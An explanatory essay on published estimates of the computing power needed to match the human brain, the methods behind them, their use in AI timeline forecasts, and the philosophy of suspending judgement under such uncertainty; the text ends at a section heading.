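# Acting on uncertain estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain

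## What is a brain compute estimate, and how does it enter a forecast of AI?

A brain compute estimate is a guess at how much computing power would be enough, with the right software, to perform the tasks a human brain performs. Researchers have published such guesses for decades. They matter mostly for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The brain is the only physical system known to do everything a person can do, so its computing power seems like a natural benchmark for a machine meant to do the same.

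Forecasting this way requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, and published estimates differ enormously. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which collects other people's estimates, gives a range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹, a million times as much.

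People who need a brain compute estimate tend to pick one and use it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ as its unit for one brain, while granting that the question "has no canonical answer". Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, converts projected chip capacity into a number of AI individuals, which requires an assumption about how many individuals a given amount of computing power supports. The alternative is to adopt no figure. Choosing between these responses requires some understanding of what the number measures and how forecasts use it.

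### Operations, rates and totals

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two estimates four orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of 10,000.

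Forecasts use FLOP/s, a rate, for the computing power needed to run an AI system, and FLOP, a total, for the computation needed to train one. Training produces the system by having it practise on examples. A machine that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

Carlsmith asks whether a computer with a given number of FLOP/s could turn the same inputs as a brain into equally good outputs, so the estimate doesn't assume that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. Example tasks include reading a description of a hard software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and taking at most a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*.

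Besides fast arithmetic, a computer also needs enough memory and fast links between its chips. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its connection strengths, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, find that memory capacity and the speed of links between chips, not raw processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Carlsmith assumes that these other resources are adequate, so a real computer with enough FLOP/s could still fail to match the brain.

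### Two lines on a graph

The classic forecast can be drawn as a graph of computing power over time. A flat line shows how much is required to match the brain, and a rising line shows how much is available at some fixed price. The forecast date is the year the lines cross.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known forecasts based on a brain compute estimate. He scaled up from the retina to estimate that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He then plotted how many MIPS $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900. That amount had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. When extended, the curve reached 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

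If the doubling time holds steady, the arithmetic is short:

years until crossing = doubling time × log₂(power required ÷ power available)

Moravec worked through a simple case in an exchange with critics. He started with a 100-MIPS workstation, set the requirement at 100 million MIPS, and assumed that the cost of computing halves each year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings, so the hardware arrives around year 20.

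A crossing date also depends on who is assumed to be paying for the computer, and how much. In the same model, researchers with machines that cost a hundred times as much reach the required power around year 14. Moravec thought the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the human brain. But he based his forecast on $1,000 machines because he doubted that anyone would devote a twenty-million-dollar computer to building one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

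### Software and training

The crossing is a date for hardware. It can serve as a forecast of AI only if the software is ready at about the same time, an assumption critics immediately challenged.

Moravec's evidence was that progress in chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition had kept pace with the speed of the machines. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that many AI researchers had long avoided exactly those fields because they saw processing power as the constraint there. They had chosen areas where they thought the constraint was how much a program knew, and faster chips are no particular reason to expect progress in those areas. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast amounts of hardware, but maintained that under the conditions of the time "computer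 power is the pacing factor for AI". He reasoned that evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ trials, so a feasible amount of engineering trial and error should manage it too. That may be right, but a better measurement of the brain would not test it, because it is a claim about engineering.

The objection is stronger for machine learning, because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour by hand, and training means running the system a great many times. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games against itself in training. Developers can therefore have enough hardware to run a system long before they have enough hardware or data to train it.

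In 2020, a V100, a common AI chip, cost roughly $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them supplied Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000. If that figure was right, many laboratories could already afford the hardware to *run* a brain-equivalent system, yet no AI system could do everything a person can. Carlsmith warned that even if the estimates were right, they did not imply that such systems would arrive soon.

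Training complicates the two-line graph but doesn't make it useless. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write, so a forecast that counts training compute already quantifies part of the software problem. In such a forecast, the brain estimate suggests how large a model must be, which helps determine how much compute training requires, instead of serving as the flat line itself.

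Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, built the best-known model of this kind around "biological anchors", which are biological quantities used as guides to the training compute required. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes the model's crossing point in terms of money, as the moment when the amount AI labs can spend on training equals the cost of training a brain-sized AI to do the hardest things people do. Hanson's objection still applies in a weaker form. As Karnofsky acknowledges, the method treats computing power as the bottleneck, whereas a lab also needs researchers, experiments and some way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the task.

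### Enough is not the same as required

The flat line is meant to show the computing power *required*, but studying the brain mostly yields a different quantity. Carlsmith explains the difference with an analogy to a bridge.

Suppose a builder wants to know whether there are enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, and the only bridge available to study is an old one. If the old bridge is made of brick, the builder can count the bricks. If it is made of steel, which is closer to the situation with brains and computers, the builder can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. Suppose the builder concludes, in either case, that 100,000 bricks are enough. The minimum is then no higher than 100,000, but the builder can't tell from the old bridge how much lower it might be, because nobody has worked out how efficient a bridge can be.

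The gap between "enough" and "required" can be very wide. A person multiplying two 32-bit numbers in their head uses a great deal of neural activity, while a computer needs only one FLOP. Carlsmith fairly adds that evolution did not shape the brain for long multiplication, and that spotting food or predators would be a better test of its abilities. Paul Christiano, one of the project's technical advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, but if it is true, the gap would be much smaller for those tasks.

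Required and sufficient amounts of computing power give a forecast different kinds of date. If a task requires at least some number of FLOP/s, the date when that much power becomes available is the earliest a machine could perform it. If the number is merely enough, a shortage of FLOP/s can't prevent the system from running after that date, but the AI could arrive sooner, with more efficient software, or decades later. Most brain-based figures are of the second kind, partly because it is generally easier to show that an amount suffices than that nothing less would do. Better neuroscience would not correct the mistake of treating such a figure as a minimum.

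### Four meanings of "equivalent to the brain"

People often speak of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. Carlsmith expected to find an agreed meaning for this term when he began his project, but he ended up with four groups of meanings, none of them satisfactory.

An estimate based on *task performance alone* is the smallest number of FLOP/s that could do what the brain does, by any method. This definition is simple and broad, but the figure depends on the theoretical limits of efficient software, which we can't observe directly in brains or existing AI systems. It is also a poor guide to what human engineers will achieve, because a program that is possible in principle may still take them a very long time to find.

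*Task performance in a brain-like way* requires a system to resemble the brain's inner workings as well as match its task performance, which makes neuroscience more directly relevant. It is hard to decide how much resemblance to require. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many FLOP/s it takes to play the video game Donkey Kong "the way" an old microprocessor plays it. One could copy every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the overall architecture, and each choice gives a different number.

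Brain emulation researchers face the same choice. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", and they consider it unresolved which details are necessary. They contrast an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer well but will probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary omits. The distinction matters less for AI timelines than for emulation, because a machine can transform the world without resembling a brain.

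*Task performance by a system someone could find* covers only systems that a particular process would produce, such as present-day training methods or a search like evolution. Carlsmith's favourite version is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to match the brain will actually use, because that number is most directly relevant to timelines. But estimating it requires answering most of the hard questions about AI research that brain estimates were meant to help us avoid.

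A brain compute estimate could state how many operations per second the brain performs, as a chip's rating does. The answer depends on what the analyst counts as an operation, because the brain opens and closes ion channels (tiny gates in the walls of its cells) far more often than it sends signals between neurons. Carlsmith proposes that any sensible definition, when applied to a V100 chip, should give the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the chip performs. Counting the FLOP/s needed to simulate each of its transistors fails this test because it gives a far larger number. A more promising definition is the number of FLOP/s needed for the most demanding useful task that a perfect programmer could get the machine to do. This definition passes the test for a chip, but to apply it to a brain, we would first have to decide what counts as programming the brain and what counts as rebuilding it.

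Carlsmith does not choose among these in his main conclusion, which is about budgets big enough to do the tasks, whether or not they are minimal, brain-like or easy to find software for. But the report also gives a best-guess median of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for something narrower, a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. The report therefore gives the same number as the answer to two different questions, and anyone who uses it needs to know which answer they are using. Some of the spread between published figures also comes from estimates answering different questions. An estimate for tracking individual molecules and an estimate for matching a person's output can differ by many orders of magnitude without contradicting each other.

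### Why a funder wanted a number

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It was funding work on potential risks from advanced AI and thought the timing of such AI was relevant to which grants it should make. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the chief executive of Anthropic, prompted the investigation by suggesting some arguments about the brain's computing power. Cotra needed the result as an input to her work on training costs, which is the main reason the report uses FLOP/s rather than memory or some other measure.

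Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, wrote the report to inform "decision-making that must proceed in the absence of conclusive evidence", and did not claim to settle the science. The report separates the question of how neuroscientists should do their work from the question of how someone who has to bet now should bet on what they will eventually find. Neuroscientists can wait for better instruments before deciding what level of detail is necessary, but Open Philanthropy had grants to make in the meantime.

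## How far apart are the estimates, and why?

Published figures run from 10¹² operations per second, for a simple count of signals between neurons, to 10⁴³, for a simulation of every molecule in the brain. Carlsmith groups the ways of making an estimate into four methods. The first is to count the brain's signals and assign each one a number of FLOP. The second is to take a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do and scale up from it. The third is to use the brain's power consumption to set an upper limit. The fourth is to compare how much information moves around inside a brain and inside a computer.

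### Counting spikes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the cell's output fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next cell slightly more or less likely to fire. The most common approach, which Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second. His low estimate is one FLOP per event. On the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount (the strength of the synapse) to the receiving cell's voltage, and one addition is one FLOP. His high estimate is 100 FLOP per event. This leaves some margin above an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allowed 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20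 milliseconds. The low end is 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high end is 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, a very simple rule applied every 10 milliseconds takes 10¹³ FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a cell's membrane, take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning probably adds no more than another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, partly because the standard training method for artificial networks only about doubles the computation they need. He expects the brain's other signals to add little. These include signals from glia, the non-neuronal cells that are about as numerous as neurons but use far less energy.

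Carlsmith's estimates for the parts all fall in about the same range because of how he made them. He started from one FLOP per spike and then checked how much would fit within 10 to 100 times that, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. He calls his low and high ends "neither principled nor fully independent".

### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method skips the biology of individual cells. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million fibres leave the retina, each reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection:

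1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has roughly 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. That is 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. His estimate assumed efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

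Later accounts give Moravec's estimate as either 10¹³ or 10¹⁴. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that both figures are his. In *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In *Robot* (1998), he scaled up by volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴. Carlsmith's literature review attributes the 10¹⁴ figure to *Mind Children*.

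The 1998 chapter gives counts of 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by those counts would give only 10¹². *Mind Children* must have used different counts or some adjustment. The choice of what to scale by can change the estimate by a factor of 100. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle ran a similar calculation in 1989 and gave a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

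Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than the mechanistic ones, since the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain and may do more than detect edges. Some neural networks that predict the spikes of the retina's output cells use 10⁷ FLOP/s or more per cell. For a million cells, that comes to 10¹³ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the entire retina. But predicting a cell's spikes could take far more computation than performing the cell's function, and Carlsmith treats these models as weak evidence.

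The functional method offers a partly separate check, because its figures for computing power come from working software. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 10¹⁴ from a model of how people locate sounds and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. The engineer Eric Drexler compared several deep learning systems with the brain functions they resemble and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough.

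### A ceiling from physics

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information: kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second

Anders Sandberg made this calculation in 2016 and got 1.6 × 10²² because he used a lower energy per bit, 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The difference is small for estimates on this subject.

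The result limits what the brain can do with its energy. It limits the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only on the assumption that a computer needs no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. That assumption could be wrong, because a physical process can use very little energy and still take a lot of computation to simulate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling, and some of the experts he consulted were quite confident that it doesn't.

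The brain is also unlikely to be near the ceiling. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bit erasures a second, which is close to the mechanistic range, although the units differ.

### Counting messages

The calculation in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in 2015, is about communication. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large random network. In the brain, synapses play the part of links, and each spike that reaches a synapse counts as following one:

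(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at a small number of computers and found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If brains have the same ratio, the result is between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

AI Impacts describes communication as a "relatively independent complement" to estimates of computation because it measures a different bottleneck. Once converted to FLOP/s, however, the communication estimate is much less independent, because it multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate, just as the mechanistic method does. It then multiplies the result by 600, where Carlsmith multiplies by 1 to 100. The 600 comes from how engineers balance processors and wiring in supercomputers, and there is no particular reason to expect the same balance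 in an evolved brain.

### The main figures

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates what it would take to run a software copy faithful enough to behave like a particular person's brain, a more demanding target than Carlsmith's. It gives a separate estimate for each level of biological detail. The report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, which included an informal poll on which level would be necessary.

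| Source | Basis | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith | Overall judgement | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more likely than not enough; under 10% that more than 10²¹ is required |
| Moravec, 1988 book | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ operations per second |
| Moravec, 1998 book | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ instructions per second |
| Landauer's principle | 20 watts at body temperature | At most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second |
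| AI Impacts | Communication, converted to FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ to a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Currents and voltages within cells | 10²² FLOP/s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Chemical concentrations within cells | 10²⁵ FLOP/s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ FLOP/s |
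| 2007 workshop poll | Apparent consensus on the level needed | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s |

Carlsmith's probabilities are his own credences, or degrees of confidence, formed by weighing arguments and expert opinion. His phrase "more likely than not" is loose enough to allow nearly even odds that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too little. But he found the mechanistic arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

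### Synapse counts and firing rates

Some of the spread comes from quantities that scientists can measure but haven't yet measured well. Two old estimates show how much this can matter. In 1996 Robert Freitas multiplied 10¹⁰ neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second. He counted each spike as one bit, divided by 64 because the largest supercomputers handled 64 bits at a time, and got about 10¹² operations per second. Two years later Nick Bostrom used 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses each and 100 spikes per second, counted each spike as five operations, and got about 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

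The second figure is about 160,000 times the first. Differences in the biological inputs account for a factor of 500, and the remaining factor of 320 comes from how each man converted a spike into operations.

The best count of neurons in an adult male brain is now about 86 billion, close to Bostrom's number. His firing rate, however, was almost certainly much too high. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averaged just 1.8 spikes a second, they would need more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith relies heavily on this kind of evidence for his range of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. He thinks 10 is possible, though Lennie would have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

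The number of synapses is still uncertain by about a factor of ten. Researchers can see synapses only with an electron microscope, and the tissue starts to decay soon after death. Firing rates are uncertain by about as much, in part because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

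Better measurements could settle both numbers, which would remove about two of the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's mechanistic range but would barely narrow the gap between 10¹⁵ and 10⁴³.

### How much biology the model has to include

That larger gap comes mainly from disagreement over how much detail a brain simulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10²⁸. Modeling single molecules instead of groups of neurons multiplies the number of things to track by 10¹² and the computation needed to update each one by 10³. The remaining factor of 10¹³ comes from the number of time steps, because the molecular model takes 10¹⁵ steps per simulated second and the simplest model takes 100.

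Whether a simulation needs all this detail depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser behaves on a large scale without following each atom, because they can summarise the small-scale dynamics. For a turbulent fluid, they have to simulate the small scale as well. If the brain is like the laser at the level of synapses, a simple rule can replace the chemistry inside each synapse. Nobody has shown at which level, if any, this holds for the whole brain.

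Even people who agree on the level can differ by thousands of times over bookkeeping. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons charges every connection for 1,000 time steps a second, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith charges a synapse only when it receives a spike, which happens at most about once a second. If he charged one FLOP per synapse for every millisecond instead, his starting point would rise from 10¹³–10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He acknowledges that this choice is doing a lot of work. (Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs for this level actually multiply to 10¹⁹, not the 10¹⁸ they print, an inconsistency Carlsmith noticed.)

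The most active dispute about how much detail matters concerns dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs. Simple models treat them as wires, but dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and produce their own spikes. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith calculates that it uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times his central figure. When the researchers removed the currents from one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

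Dario Amodei proposed a reason to expect a much smaller compute requirement. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the total through a non-linear function that takes 10 FLOP, it uses 1,010 FLOP. If it instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear function before the cell body combines the results, it uses only 1,120 FLOP. Since dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these branch points than inputs, so under these assumptions the increase can't exceed about elevenfold.

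Most of the experts whose reactions Carlsmith reports were sympathetic to the argument, and one was sceptical. However, the elevenfold limit applies only when every input requires computation at every time step. If inputs require computation only when a spike arrives but the branches need updating every millisecond, dendrites could multiply the total computation by 100 or 1,000.

Beniaguev's result also has limits as evidence for a high figure. The network predicted the behaviour of another simulation rather than a living cell, and the researchers thought a smaller network might be enough. Predicting a system can also take more computation than the system itself could perform, as in Carlsmith's example of a supercomputer forecasting a hurricane. The researchers suggested a more direct test, in which a real neuron would be taught a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten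 digits. If a single neuron could do that, the case for high figures would be much stronger, but Paul Christiano was very sceptical that one could.

Counting operations at too fine a level can greatly inflate an estimate. For example, a V100 chip has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at 10⁹ cycles per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting synapses may inflate estimates for the brain in the same way. There is some evidence that only about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, and Carlsmith said he would investigate this first if he had more time. But a model that is too coarse wouldn't perform the brain's tasks at all.

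Research into how much detail a simulation needs could narrow this part of the range far more than better synapse counts could. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest simulating the same system at several resolutions to find out when leaving out detail starts to change its behaviour. The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious place to begin because it has only 302 neurons and researchers had mapped its wiring by 1986. When Carlsmith wrote his report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions, and a shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle.

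### Units and second-hand figures

Other differences would disappear if people agreed on their terms. Some estimates count bits, while others count instructions, synaptic operations or FLOP, and some reviews list them together as though these units were interchangeable. Authors also answer different questions. For example, the workshop's range is for copying a brain, while Carlsmith's lower range is for matching its performance.

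Copying figures from one review to another adds further confusion. The philosopher Paul Thagard made an estimate based on the number of proteins in the brain, which Carlsmith lists as 10²¹ calculations per second and Sandberg and Bostrom list as 10²³. The physicist Jack Tuszynski based his estimate on microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, and the same two reviews list it as 10²¹ and 10²⁸ respectively. The two figures for Tuszynski's estimate differ by seven orders of magnitude, and the higher one equals the top of the range that AI Impacts collected. Authors could fix this problem by stating their unit and the question they are answering, but neuroscience research can't.

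### Why agreement is weak evidence

Carlsmith's review lists nine estimates that multiply synapses by a firing rate and assign some unit of computation to each spike, from Merkle's in 1989 to the physicist Max Tegmark's in 2017. They fall between about 10¹² and 10¹⁷. All nine would be wrong if spikes through synapses were the wrong thing to count, so they aren't nine separate pieces of evidence that the answer lies in that range.

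Experts' opinions have a similar problem, since Carlsmith found that they depended heavily on what each expert took as the default. Some experts start with simple models that have worked in a few cases and ask for a strong reason to add anything. Others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for proof that a simplification captures everything that matters. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating *C. elegans*, argued for starting with the most conservative estimates because so much is unknown. There is little decisive evidence either way, so experts usually keep the default they started with.

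Many of the experts acknowledged that such views come from sources such as gut feeling, the assumptions of their training and the wish for their own research to be important or tractable. The popularity of simple models in neuroscience is also only indirect evidence, because a researcher may choose a model that is easy to run and understand without believing that it could do everything a neuron does.

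The experts were not a representative sample either. Carlsmith spoke to people with relevant expertise who were willing to talk, finding some through other interviewees and some through professional connections. He thought this selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. Several of the simplifying arguments, including one FLOP per spike and the limit on dendrites, came from Amodei, the adviser who had prompted the project. This is a reason not to count his arguments and the sympathetic interviews as fully independent, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

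The Oxford workshop's 13 listed participants were also a selected group, since they had come to discuss brain emulation. They included Merkle and Freitas, who had both published estimates. Two participants were more optimistic than the rest about simple models, while two thought that emulation might at first require tracking proteins and their arrangement inside cells, which would take 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s.

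### Has the range narrowed?

Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude and the workshop poll's spans seven, mostly because Carlsmith asked an easier question. The clearest real progress has been on firing rates, where evidence about energy use has made the old assumption of 100 spikes per second very hard to defend.

More recent work on emulation has not settled the main disagreement, which is about how detailed a simulation must be. In the workshop talk *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) suggested that the task may be easier than people assume, especially if a simulation at the level of circuits is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's participants were already disagreeing in 2007 about whether it is, and Zanichelli and colleagues still left the question open in 2025.

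They name three capabilities that emulation requires: recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and running the resulting model in a body. Progress on the first two should improve the figures for firing rates and synapses. Researchers need the third to test whether a model built from those figures behaves like the original animal, and therefore to learn how much biological detail it can safely leave out.

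## What would it mean to suspend judgement, or to adopt a central estimate?

It may be a long time before anyone knows how much biological detail a model of the brain needs. Until then, people who need a brain compute estimate can respond in at least five ways, which differ in how much they commit to. The table shows what someone taking each approach might say about the claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain.

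| Response | What the person holds | Answer to "10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough" |
|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | No answer and no best guess | "I have no view, and I won't put a probability on it." |
| Bounds only | Limits on the answer, with no view about what lies between them | "It could be. I'm only willing to say that 10²² is enough." |
| Set of probabilities | Several probability distributions at once | "Somewhere between 7% and 69% likely." |
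| One broad distribution | A single probability for each range of answers | "50% likely." |
| Single working number | One figure, used as if it were correct | "I'll assume so and work from there." |

A provisional central estimate combines the last two. The person picks a middle figure to work from, states the spread around it, and revises it when the evidence changes. Carlsmith comes close to this, since he gives a median of about 10¹⁵ and warns that his numbers "should be held lightly".

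### Declining to answer

In *Suspended Judgment*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2013) argues that suspending judgement takes more than having no belief either way. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgement about it. It also isn't enough to have thought about the question without forming a belief. In one of her examples, a reader starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother served on a jury in 1970, but then the plumber calls and the reader forgets the question. Refusing to form a belief isn't enough either, because someone terrified of spiders might refuse to think about spiders' eyesight at all.

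Friedman concludes that suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, which she describes as something like "committed indecision". Someone who suspends judgement about brain compute has typically considered the question and decided that, for them, it is still open. Most people have never heard of FLOP/s, so they are ignorant about brain compute rather than suspending judgement on it.

In *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024), Friedman argues that people suspend judgement about questions, not about lists of possible answers. Someone can suspend judgement about what the earth's core is made of without having the concept of sulphur, even though "sulphur" is one possible answer. Similarly, someone can suspend judgement about how many FLOP/s are enough to match the human brain without having heard of dendrites.

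Friedman also thinks that suspending judgement, like curiosity, involves at least a mild interest in the answer. The philosopher Matt McGrath objects that people sometimes suspend judgement by putting a question out of their minds until better evidence arrives. Friedman replies that someone who loses all interest has gone back to merely lacking a belief. McGrath's *Being neutral* treats agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgement as three different ways of being neutral. Both accounts allow people to suspend judgement without doing any research, so a funder could suspend judgement about brain compute while waiting for neuroscientists to make progress.

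More importantly for brain estimates, Friedman allows a person who suspends judgement to favour one answer. On her account, Carlsmith could suspend judgement about whether 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough while thinking it more likely than not. Such suspension is compatible with using a central estimate. Full suspension, the first response in the table, rules out even a best guess, so a person has to choose between it and adopting a figure.

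### Why "no idea" is not 50%

People often give a probability of 50% when they have no idea whether something is true. Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, uses a lottery example to argue against equating the two. If a large lottery has one more winning ticket than losing tickets, a ticket holder who knows this should be slightly more than 50% confident of winning, but it still seems right for them to suspend judgement about whether they have won.

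A credence of 50% can also rest on plenty of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin known to be fair, which has landed heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. Most people would give heads 50% in both cases. The balance of the evidence is the same, but its weight, or how much of it there is, differs. A defender of single probabilities can answer that this difference appears when new evidence arrives, because one more toss should barely change a person's credence in heads for the first coin but could change it a lot for the second.

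Giving 50% to every claim about brain compute is a very strong opinion. Suppose someone who has no idea how much is needed gives 50% to "10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough" and 50% to "10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough". The second claim is true whenever the first is, so equal probabilities mean there is no chance that the requirement lies between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷.

Another approach is to use a uniform distribution, which treats every possible value as equally likely. The encyclopedia describes Jake Chandler's argument that this is not the same as suspending judgement. If two quantities express the same fact, suspending judgement about one should mean suspending judgement about the other. But a uniform distribution over a quantity X gives a non-uniform distribution over 1/X.

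Treating every value in a range as equally likely can give opposite conclusions about the brain, depending on the units. Suppose the requirement is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with every value equally likely. About 99% of that range lies above 10¹⁵, so there is only a 1% chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. The same range implies that a machine with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could match between 1 and 10,000 brains. If all of those numbers of brains are equally likely instead, there is a 99% chance that the machine could match at least 100. Matching 100 brains with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s means that 10¹⁵ is enough for one, so the change of units has raised the probability of the same claim from 1% to 99%.

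Spreading the probability evenly over the exponents avoids this problem and gives 50% both ways. That makes it a better choice for this quantity, but it isn't neutral, because it assumes that each factor of ten deserves equal weight and it depends on where the range ends. If the top of the range moves from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹, the chance that 10¹⁵ is enough falls from 50% to 25%.

### Bounds and sets of probabilities

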